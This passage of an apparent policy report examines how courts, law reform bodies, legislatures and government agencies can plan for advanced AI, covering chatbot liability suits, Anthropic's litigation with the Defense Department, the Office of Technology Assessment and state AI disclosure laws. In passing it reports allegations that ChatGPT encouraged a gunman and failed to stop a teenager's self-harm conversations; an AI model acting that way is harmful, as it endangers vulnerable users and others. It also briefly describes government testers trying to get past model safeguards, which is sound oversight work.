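A claimant could rely instead on the state's duty to protect life, but two older German cases suggest how a court would respond. In 1978 the same court upheld the law that permitted a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. It held that citizens must bear the remaining risk once experts consider an accident practically impossible, although the legislature must reconsider the law if the facts change. In 2010 it refused to hear a woman who feared that the particle collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would create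 black holes and destroy the Earth. It held that she had to show a plausible link between the experiment and the harm, however great the harm, because otherwise anyone could stop any research by inventing a terrible enough warning. Someone who sued over the risk of human extinction from AI would have much better evidence than she did, including warnings from AI developers, but would also have to show a plausible link.

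The climate reasoning would fit best where a law permits a step that is hard to reverse and has measurable effects, such as the state handing a public service to AI systems and losing the staff who could run it without them.

### Fuller's argument about connected problems

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought some problems are unsuitable for courts regardless of timing. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he defined adjudication as a process in which each affected party takes part by presenting evidence and reasoned argument for a decision in its favour. This stops working when a problem is "polycentric", meaning its parts all affect one another. Fuller compared such a problem to a spider's web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

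Fuller gave the example of a collector who left her paintings to two museums in equal shares without saying who should get which. A judge can decide who owns one disputed painting, but dividing a collection is different because assigning the first picture changes the arguments about all the others. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellini. When courts take on such problems, Fuller expected that either the decision fails and someone has to revise it, the judge quietly consults outsiders and guesses at unproven facts, or the judge reduces the problem to something a court can answer.

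A Florida lawsuit shows how most of the people affected by a court ruling on AI could be outside the case. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn. If a judge created such a duty, its effects would depend on how many innocent users companies reported, what the police did with the reports, and whether troubled people stopped confiding in chatbots or moved to a model with no monitoring.

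There are good replies to Fuller. Abram Chayes described in *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation* (1976) how American judges were already overseeing the reform of schools and prisons, with many parties, outside experts and orders that they revised over years. Jeff King, in *The Pervasiveness of Polycentricity* (2008), pointed out that connected problems turn up throughout ordinary judging, including in tax cases. If such problems disqualified courts, courts would have to give up much of what they do well. Fuller himself accepted that almost every dispute has some polycentric elements and that the question is one of degree.

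These replies show that courts can manage complicated institutions that already exist. Planning for AI is harder because an AI company may replace its model several times in the first three years of a lawsuit, while a prison changes little in that time.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Discovery lets each side in an American civil case demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath before trial. In January 2026, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a federal judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Confidentiality orders often restrict such material to the parties' lawyers and experts, so outside analysts, like the rest of the public, mostly rely on complaints, trial exhibits and judgments.

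*Deaths after chatbot use.* In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 coordinated lawsuits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. The cases depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because strict liability can apply to a defective product, while a claimant injured by a service usually has to prove negligence.

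A legislature could resolve that legal uncertainty without waiting for the verdicts. The EU has already done so with its revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit, brought a federal suit, *Musk v. OpenAI*, in August 2024 over the company's turn towards profit. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that he lost the $150 billion case in May 2026. The evidence is still useful for studying how AI companies govern themselves. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that he had written a 52-page memo for the board accusing chief executive Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. He also testified that the board discussed a merger with Anthropic after it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He gave this testimony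 nearly two years after the events.

Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to sue the government in two courts because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington.

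Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes months of private emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a senior defence official. It also shows that the government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, dated after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Anthropic received some of the supporting papers only after it sued. The day after the formal designation, the same official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a contract.

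The technical evidence is more useful for long-range work. Anthropic's limits on military use were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. The department and outside cloud companies tested each new version before use. Anyone drafting rules for military AI needs to know who controls a model once the customer has it, and a court established this for one company's models.

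The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority gave little weight to the lack of a remote switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for its public views on AI safety, while the Washington majority thought it had acted because the company refused a contract term.

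On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, was still predicting on 20 November that the court would agree. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that Judge Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. The judge did not need to answer that question to decide the case, but the answer would matter to a government planning to regulate or override such choices. Guariglia's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

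### Liability as a reason to look ahead

Courts also affect the future through what people expect them to do. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to search for dangers before release, and its insurer has a reason to check. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Such exclusions help analysts because they suggest which losses insurers think they cannot price. Rulings can also change plans quickly. After Anthropic's defeat in Washington, lawyers advised defence contractors to assess whether to drop its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

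This incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most $100 million, because it can lose no more than its $100 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to consider only a hundredth of the expected harm.

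*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe, courts award extra damages to reflect the larger risk. Developers would then have to pay before a catastrophe left them unable to. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and the earlier evidence on long-range forecasting gives little reason to trust that estimate.

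### How courts limit other institutions' plans

Judges also decide whether an agency has the power to carry out what its analysts recommend. For 40 years, American courts followed *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency could therefore stretch an old law to cover a technology that Congress had not foreseen. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. Judges must now determine the best reading themselves, though they may still draw on the agency's view. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for example to set "reasonable" standards.

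Justice Elena Kagan, who dissented, had used AI as an example at the hearing, arguing that Congress can hardly see a week ahead on the subject and must expect experts to fill the gaps. The majority answered that *Chevron* made law unstable, since each new administration could change how it read a statute. That is a fair point for long-range planning, which is harder if a rule lasts only until the next election.

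Two other decisions add to the uncertainty. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) lets a company sue over a regulation within six years of when the regulation first injures it, so a new firm can challenge a very old rule.

Suppose an agency wants to require safety tests for AI agents under a consumer protection statute from the 1970s. Its lawyers once had to show that their reading of the statute was reasonable. Now they have to predict whether a judge would find it the best reading, and whether the tests would cost enough that the agency needs clear statutory authority to require them. If the agency's authority is doubtful, the plan needs a new statute, which can add years.

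The exact wording of that statute will matter. In one of the laws that Hegseth used against Anthropic, Congress defined a supply-chain risk as something an "adversary" might do. The Washington judges read the other law to cover "any person", even without a bad motive, and said they had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the first, narrower law.

### Law reform bodies

Parliament created the Law Commission of England and Wales in 1965 to keep the whole of the law under review, which gives it a clear mandate to look ahead. With its Scottish counterpart, it began to study automated vehicles in 2018, consulted three times and published its final report in January 2022. It recommended that when a car drives itself, the company behind the system, not the person in the driving seat, should be responsible for how it drives. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the government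 aims to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The commissioners dealt with the question before such cars were on sale in Britain, which courts could not have done, but the whole process is expected to take about nine years, which is a long time in AI development.

The Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* came out in July 2025. It explains that when an AI system causes harm while acting without instructions, there may be no person whose fault caused it. Many legal rules also depend on what someone knew or intended, and it is unclear how these rules apply to software. The paper raises the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality, so that a victim could sue the system itself, but it makes no recommendations. In September 2025 the Commission took on product liability and automated decisions by public bodies, two narrower topics that bear on AI.

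Ministers have agreed to give an interim response to the Commission's reports within six months and a full one within a year. Few advisory bodies have such a definite route to a decision. But the Commission normally takes on a project only if the relevant department shows a serious intention to reform the law, so a subject that ministers prefer to avoid may never get onto its programme.

The *American Law Institute* is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics. It has no official power, but courts often follow its texts. Its 1965 statement of strict liability for defective products became the law in most American states. In October 2024 it launched a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld of New York University. There are too few decided cases for one of the Institute's usual restatements of existing law, so the project will produce "principles", which can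 recommend new rules. Drafts have to pass through advisers, a governing council and the members, so these projects usually take several years. This one is still being drafted, and judges in the first chatbot cases have had to work without it.

*Rule-making committees* set court procedures. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence. When a party offers AI output without an expert to explain it, the judge would have to apply the reliability tests used for expert witnesses. Public comment closed in February 2026. The rule must then win approval from two committees, from the Judicial Conference and from the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

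The committee also drafted a rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images, but held it back because few had yet appeared in court. It can return to the draft if the problem grows. This is a small example of the preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend, though the committee's remit covers only federal court proceedings. Legal research institutes can take on broader questions, but they lack the official standing of these bodies.

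### Signs of asking too much of courts

A court ruling can come too late to affect the decision it reviews. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. If the company wins, it may recover its reputation and some business, but the military will have chosen its suppliers before the court ruled.

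Another is a string of similar lawsuits about a question that needs one national answer. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in them. Eight courts may now give different answers about the same product, and the company could settle before any of them rules. A settlement has already ended one important test case. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The company and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the point.

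Commissioners should also be wary of plans that depend on judges supervising AI systems for years. The Washington court was uneasy about this even at an early stage of Anthropic's case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the company's possible losses against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. An order to keep a model safe would raise the same difficulty, because somebody would have to test every new version, and a court has no staff to do it.

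## Legislatures and their research offices

A legislature can hold hearings about a harm that nobody has suffered yet, order an agency to study it, and pass a law years in advance, without waiting for somebody to sue. Scherer doubted that legislatures do this often, and research on voters and on the US Congress gives his doubt some support.

### Why legislators rarely look far ahead

Members of the US House of Representatives face an election every two years. A member who votes to spend money on preventing a disaster ten years away has to defend the cost at the next election, and may have left office before anyone benefits.

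The best-known evidence on how voters respond comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the 3,141 US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They tested whether the president's party gained votes in a county after spending there rose, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

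Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there. Healy and Malhotra separately estimated, based on a 1% rise in relief spending nationwide, that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although they estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

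The $15 is an average across the projects that the government chose, so the next project might be worth less. The study also measured votes for the president's party, so applying it to members of Congress is an inference. Voters responded to relief that went directly to individuals but not to shared relief such as clearing debris, so they may care less about timing than about what reaches them personally. A public laboratory for testing AI would appeal little to voters on either basis, because its benefits come late and go to everyone.

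Other researchers think voters care more than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who concluded that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could win votes with it. The two findings are compatible, since people may favour preparedness in principle without learning which politician paid for it. If so, a legislator who backs long-range work on AI has to publicise it to get any credit.

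Congress also has few people to do the work. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman, 2020) reports that a new Republican majority cut House committee staff from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996. The House science committee had 92 staff in 1994 and 51 in 2016. Members also moved their personal staff towards answering constituents, and the share of those staff working in Washington fell from 62% in 1985 to 49% in 2005.

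Meanwhile, the amount of AI legislation has grown. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* (2026) counts 1,346 AI bills in 48 state legislatures in 2026. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. Companies offer briefings to supply the knowledge that staff lack. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on federal lobbying, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These briefings can be accurate and still leave out whatever would hurt the company, and a generalist staffer is unlikely to notice.

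### Callander's race between learning and lobbying

Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes lawmakers as racing against the industry's growing power. They cannot write good rules until they know what harm AI does, and they learn most of this by watching people use it. But wider use also makes the industry larger and better able to block rules it dislikes. By the time lawmakers know which rule they want, they may no longer be able to pass it. Slowing the industry down would not solve the problem, because it would also slow what lawmakers learn.

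In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how much the public likes it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where they can decide elections. These do not always grow with sales. The cryptocurrency industry employs few people, but it used its wealth to become the largest political donor in the 2024 US elections.

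Early leaders may also lobby for technical standards that suit their own methods and disadvantage competitors. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods even if better ones exist. An analyst who forecasts AI progress from the technology alone would miss this.

Callander suggests two remedies. The legislature could give an independent agency authority over AI early, before the industry is strong enough to shape the agency, and say clearly which agency is in charge so that companies cannot choose a friendly one. Or it could keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for example by keeping the firms with the most money separate from those with the most jobs. Callander accepts that the first remedy risks capture of the agency. The second would require lawmakers to break up or restructure companies for political reasons, which the companies would fight.

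His argument is short and uses no equations or data. The industry also sometimes loses. In 2025 the Senate removed a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a large budget bill, and the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* criticised the decision for leaving companies with a patchwork of laws. Even so, the argument gives another reason to commission analysis early. It makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the votes needed to change a technology may disappear before the technology becomes hard to change. Analysts should therefore estimate both how long a proposal will remain politically possible and when the technology will arrive.

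### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress once had an office, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to give it early warning about new technologies. It created the OTA in 1972, partly because most expert testimony about these technologies came from the government departments that wanted to fund them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) describes the office's legal design.

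The chair of a congressional committee could request a study, either on their own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The office's governing board could also request one, as could the director after consulting the board, but ordinary members of Congress could not do so on their own.

The board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The director was a nonvoting member. The board could subpoena testimony and documents by majority vote, and government departments had to supply information when the office asked. On paper, OTA had better access to non-public facts than almost any research body today.

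Congress capped the permanent staff, at 143 in the later years, so the office relied heavily on contractors, who helped define the question as well as answer it. Panels of outside experts and interested groups advised on each study, and other specialists reviewed the draft. According to Graves and Schuman, a full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages.

The final report described several policy options and the likely consequences of each but did not recommend one, which left elected members to choose between competing values. Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* notes that members on opposite sides of an issue could cite the same report.

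OTA produced about 750 publications in 23 years, including background papers and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. At the end it cost about $22 million a year. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican on its board, told the Senate in 1995 that its studies had persuaded Congress to add pneumonia vaccines and cervical smear tests to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. He also credited it with saving $368 million on a government computer purchase. Grassley was trying to save the office, so his figures may be generous, but few advisory bodies can show results as traceable as the Medicare changes.

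### The case against OTA, and its abolition

The most common complaint was that OTA was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that its reports often arrived well after Congress had made the decision. Eighteen months is not long for a study of the next 20 years, but it is too long for one that depends on what the best AI models can do, since several new generations of models may appear before the report is published. An office working on AI would need to publish its technical findings in stages and update them.

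Critics also accused OTA of duplicating other agencies' work. Congress already had the Congressional Research Service, which summarises existing knowledge for members, and an audit agency now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Representative Ron Packard, who led the House's 1995 cuts to the legislative branch, praised OTA's staff but argued that these agencies could do the same work. Defenders replied that the two agencies lacked the scientists and outside panels to do it.

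The most damaging charge was bias. In the 1980s OTA doubted that President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, would work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, claimed in a 1984 paper that some OTA staff had set out to discredit the programme, though it also praised the office's quality controls. Later events did not vindicate the shield as Reagan had described it, but a research office can lose the trust of half its clients even when it is right. Democrats controlled the House from when OTA began work until 1995, which made Republican suspicion more likely.

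Richard Sclove made a different criticism of OTA, writing for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. He argued that analysts make value judgments when they choose which effects to study and how to frame them, so they mislead readers if they claim to be purely objective. His argument also applies to studies of AI, where counting lost jobs but ignoring who controls the models is a political choice. Mixed panels can expose such choices, but analysts still have to make them.

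Republicans won the House in the 1994 elections and promised to cut spending, beginning with Congress itself. Graves and Schuman argue that the symbolic value of cutting OTA mattered far more than complaints about its work. A Heritage representative told Congress in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work" but that abolishing it would give Republicans moral authority to cut elsewhere. Some Democrats agreed, and Senator Harry Reid called the office a luxury. An attempt to move a smaller version into the Congressional Research Service, which is part of the Library of Congress, failed after the Library's head opposed it.

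OTA's design contributed to its closure. Because it mainly served committee chairs, most members had never asked it for anything and had little reason to defend it. Its balanced board did more to protect the content of its reports than its budget.

### Attempts to replace it

Congress stopped funding OTA without repealing the law that created it, so a single budget line could bring it back. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) describes a House proposal to do this with $6 million, which the Senate did not accept. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) traces a separate bill to modernise the office. The bill had 51 House co-sponsors when it was first introduced in 2019, then 31 and 11 in the next two Congresses. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million again. Graves now thinks an equivalent office would cost closer to $100 million a year, so even a successful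 request would have paid for only a small start.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over part of the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It carried out a $500,000 pilot study on biometric border checks in 2002. Outside reviewers praised the pilot but warned that GAO had the culture of an audit organisation. In 2019, GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. That same year, two Democratic congressmen who wanted OTA back said that "GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." GAO disagrees, saying it now looks for technologies that could disrupt American life within ten years.

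Its publication list gives some support to both sides. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), Brown, GAO's acting head, lists 44 technology assessments since 2019, including unfinished ones. Three cover generative AI's training, commercial development, and effects on people and the environment. Several others cover AI in a particular field, such as drug development. None of the titles refers to transformative AI. The team also publishes papers on emerging trends, the first two of which covered subjects such as gene editing, neural implants and general-purpose robots.

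This may reflect what Congress asks for more than what the staff could do. GAO spends at least 95% of its resources on work that Congress requests or requires by law. A committee that wants GAO to study how AI agents could change liability law by 2036 will probably have to request the study.

The team's future also depends on political disputes that have nothing to do with AI, so nobody can promise ten years of follow-up. In 2025 a House bill proposed a deep cut to GAO's budget, and MeriTalk reported that GAO's head at the time warned of losing at least 2,200 people, or 63% of the staff. FedScoop reports that GAO escaped the cut but lost almost 200 employees. In May 2026 a House committee voted 34–28 to cut GAO's budget by $200 million. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) explains that GAO had angered the White House by investigating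 whether it was unlawfully withholding federal money. In November, Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) reported on another bill that would instead give GAO nearly 6% more.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body set up by Congress, has drafted two bills to make this work more secure. Its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would write the GAO team into law for ten years, give it $13.4 million a year, and require it to scan for distant trends. The team would also have to tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could study for them, which might create the wider support that OTA lacked.

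The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a Congressional Science and Technology Advisor with a five-year term. Government agencies would have to give the advisor any information they could legally share. The advisor would also help committees to hire technical staff and hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology leaders. Those briefings could continue the existing dependence on companies unless independent experts responded to what the technology leaders said. The commission published both texts as drafts and was still inviting members of Congress to sponsor the first.

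### Parliamentary offices in Germany and Finland

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under contract, so the analysts work for a scientific employer while members of parliament choose the subjects. Representatives of all the parliamentary parties normally make this choice by consensus. This gives every party a stake in the office, but it may make it harder to get a study approved on a subject that one party wants to avoid.

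The office has shown it can work quickly. Transformer notes that Germany was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT, which was a third of OTA's average time for a study. There is less evidence that the study changed a decision, partly because the EU set the main binding rules for such models.

A better example of its influence is a 2011 study of a long power cut across a large area. The analysts examined what would happen to water, food, hospitals and communications, and found that normal supplies would break down within days. Emergency planners in Germany have used the scenario ever since. The study was valuable because it showed how one failure would cause others, even though it did not predict a blackout. A similar study could examine what happens when a widely used AI model fails or becomes unavailable.

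Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all sitting legislators. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. This requires the prime minister's office to consider the long term regularly and gives legislators a formal occasion to disagree.

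In April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the committee held a hearing at which members questioned a system built on OpenAI's GPT-3. But it handles little ordinary legislation, and the evidence that its reports changed particular laws is weak. Its main effect is probably that members take what they learn to other committees or into government. A commissioner who needs a bill amended by a fixed date would do better with the committee responsible for that bill.

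### What only a legislature can do

Suppose analysts find that a mandatory safety test would delay useful medical AI by a year and slightly reduce the chance of a disaster. More research can make both estimates more precise, but it cannot determine how many patients should lose a year of treatment in exchange for the lower risk. Scherer reserved such choices for elected legislators, and OTA's practice of offering options without recommending one suited this division of work.

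Legislatures can also create and pay for other institutions. They can require an agency to look ahead, as Congress did when it ordered the Pentagon to form a committee on the future of AI. Think tanks and universities can propose such bodies but cannot give them legal powers.

The most useful power for an analyst is often the power to compel disclosure. Three American states have used it on frontier AI developers.

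California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, update it at least once a year, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The emergency office also receives summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which the public may never see. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

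New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. The act requires similar frameworks but gives companies only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require this.

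Before these laws, a company could decide whether to publish a safety policy and could change it later without announcing it. Analysts can now compare companies' commitments and see when they change. But a framework is still a company's own account of itself, so studying it does not count as access to non-public facts. The incident reports and internal risk summaries are more valuable, but outsiders will not see most of them. California exempts them from its public records law, although the emergency office must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Companies can also redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security.

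State officials will therefore know more than independent researchers. Anyone commissioning a study of AI accidents could ask a state agency to do the part that requires confidential records, or to answer specific questions from those records. The audits may also help, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework may not assess whether the framework was good enough.

### Federal legislation in late 2026

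Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models. The GUARD Act would require age verification for chatbot users. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would go much further but has not become law either.

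Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to start again. This happens at the end of every Congress, and it disrupts long-range work because the staff who understood a proposal may have left before its next hearing. A commissioner can reduce the loss by publishing the evidence behind a draft separately, so that a new sponsor can use it.

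Federal law can also override state law. The ten-year ban that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked many state AI rules, and a future Congress could try again. Analysts who build a ten-year study on California's incident data should plan for the possibility that the data might stop. A federal statute could instead improve the data by requiring every developer to report the same facts in one format.

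### Review clauses

A legislature that acts before it fully understands a technology can include a review clause or a sunset clause in the law. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the law and report back by a set date. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Both help with Collingridge's problem because they schedule a second decision for a time when people should know more.

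Brown describes a trial that worked. In December 2020 Congress let the Social Security Administration share its full death records with the Treasury for three years, to stop payments to dead people. The Treasury found that the sharing identified, prevented or recovered $109 million in payment errors in its first year, and Congress then made the arrangement permanent. The trial had a clear measure of success and an agency that could calculate it, which most AI laws will lack. Because the disasters that a safety rule prevented are hard to count, the evaluation would have to use more immediate measures, such as how many dangerous faults testers found before release.

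The surveillance law that journalists and lawyers challenged in *Clapper* shows how renewal can go wrong. It was due to expire at the end of 2023, and Congress could not agree on changes. Members extended it for four months and then, in April 2024, for another two years. The deadline forced a debate, but much of it took place when legislators had to renew the law quickly or lose the power altogether. An independent evaluation published a year before the deadline would leave more time to write an amendment.

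The review date is hard to choose for AI. The *Tech FUTURES* draft schedules an evaluation near the end of the GAO team's ten years, which may suit a research office but would be far too late for a definition of a dangerous model. California chose a better interval for definitions. Every year from 2027, its technology department must consider whether the law's definitions still fit and recommend changes to the legislature. Legislators could also tie a review to an event, such as the first serious accident involving an AI agent, so that no one has to forecast the right year.

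No clause can force a future majority to act on what it learns. The law that founded OTA is still in force, but Congress has not funded the office for 30 years. Callander's argument is also a reason for caution about sunset clauses. If the AI industry has become much more powerful by the renewal date, it can end a safety law just by delaying the vote. A legislature that expects this should keep the law in force by default, require an annual review of its details, and reserve automatic expiry for emergency powers that would be dangerous for a government to keep.

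## Government agencies

When a legislature orders long-range analysis, a government agency usually does the work. Scherer ranked agencies first for expertise because their specialists work on one field all year. Some agencies can also test AI models before release, read classified intelligence or advise ministers in private. But ministers decide what an agency may study, how many people it can hire and whether anyone outside government may read the results.

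To prepare for advanced AI, government testing bodies measure what new models can do, foresight units write scenarios, and defence and intelligence offices plan for conflict, mostly in secret.

### Testing bodies

Before releasing a model, a developer may let government testers use it, sometimes with its safeguards switched off so they can see the worst it could do. The testers give it tasks in fields such as hacking and biology, try to get past its safeguards, and report their findings to the developer. Ministers can learn about a danger this way before the public is exposed to it.

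Britain set up the first national institute for this work, the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. It describes itself as a research organisation "in the heart of the UK government". It has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements with companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* nevertheless notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart.

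The AI Security Institute published its first public overview of the field in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the overview draws on two years of tests in areas such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour. The institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Ministers can extend such a trend a year or two ahead, but it is little help in predicting 2036. Even present capabilities are hard to measure. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that a test may underestimate a model if the testers give it too little computing power.

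The institute looks further ahead in some of its newer work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The government is also considering how organisations should report near misses. Both projects prepare for a kind of event without predicting when it will happen.

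The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Transformer reports that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington, but no company or federal agency has to follow their advice.

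In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable for almost three weeks. The centre appears to have tested the technology days earlier, and its head was reportedly briefed on the technology's capabilities. According to Transformer, these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre had expertise and access but no reliable way to influence the decision.

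The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able under the AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

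The office can also collect forecasts. Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models are asked to estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. If the office keeps these estimates and later scores them against what happened, it will have a record of what companies expected that no university or think tank could compile.

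| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None, relies on agreements | None, relies on agreements | Yes, with fines for refusal |
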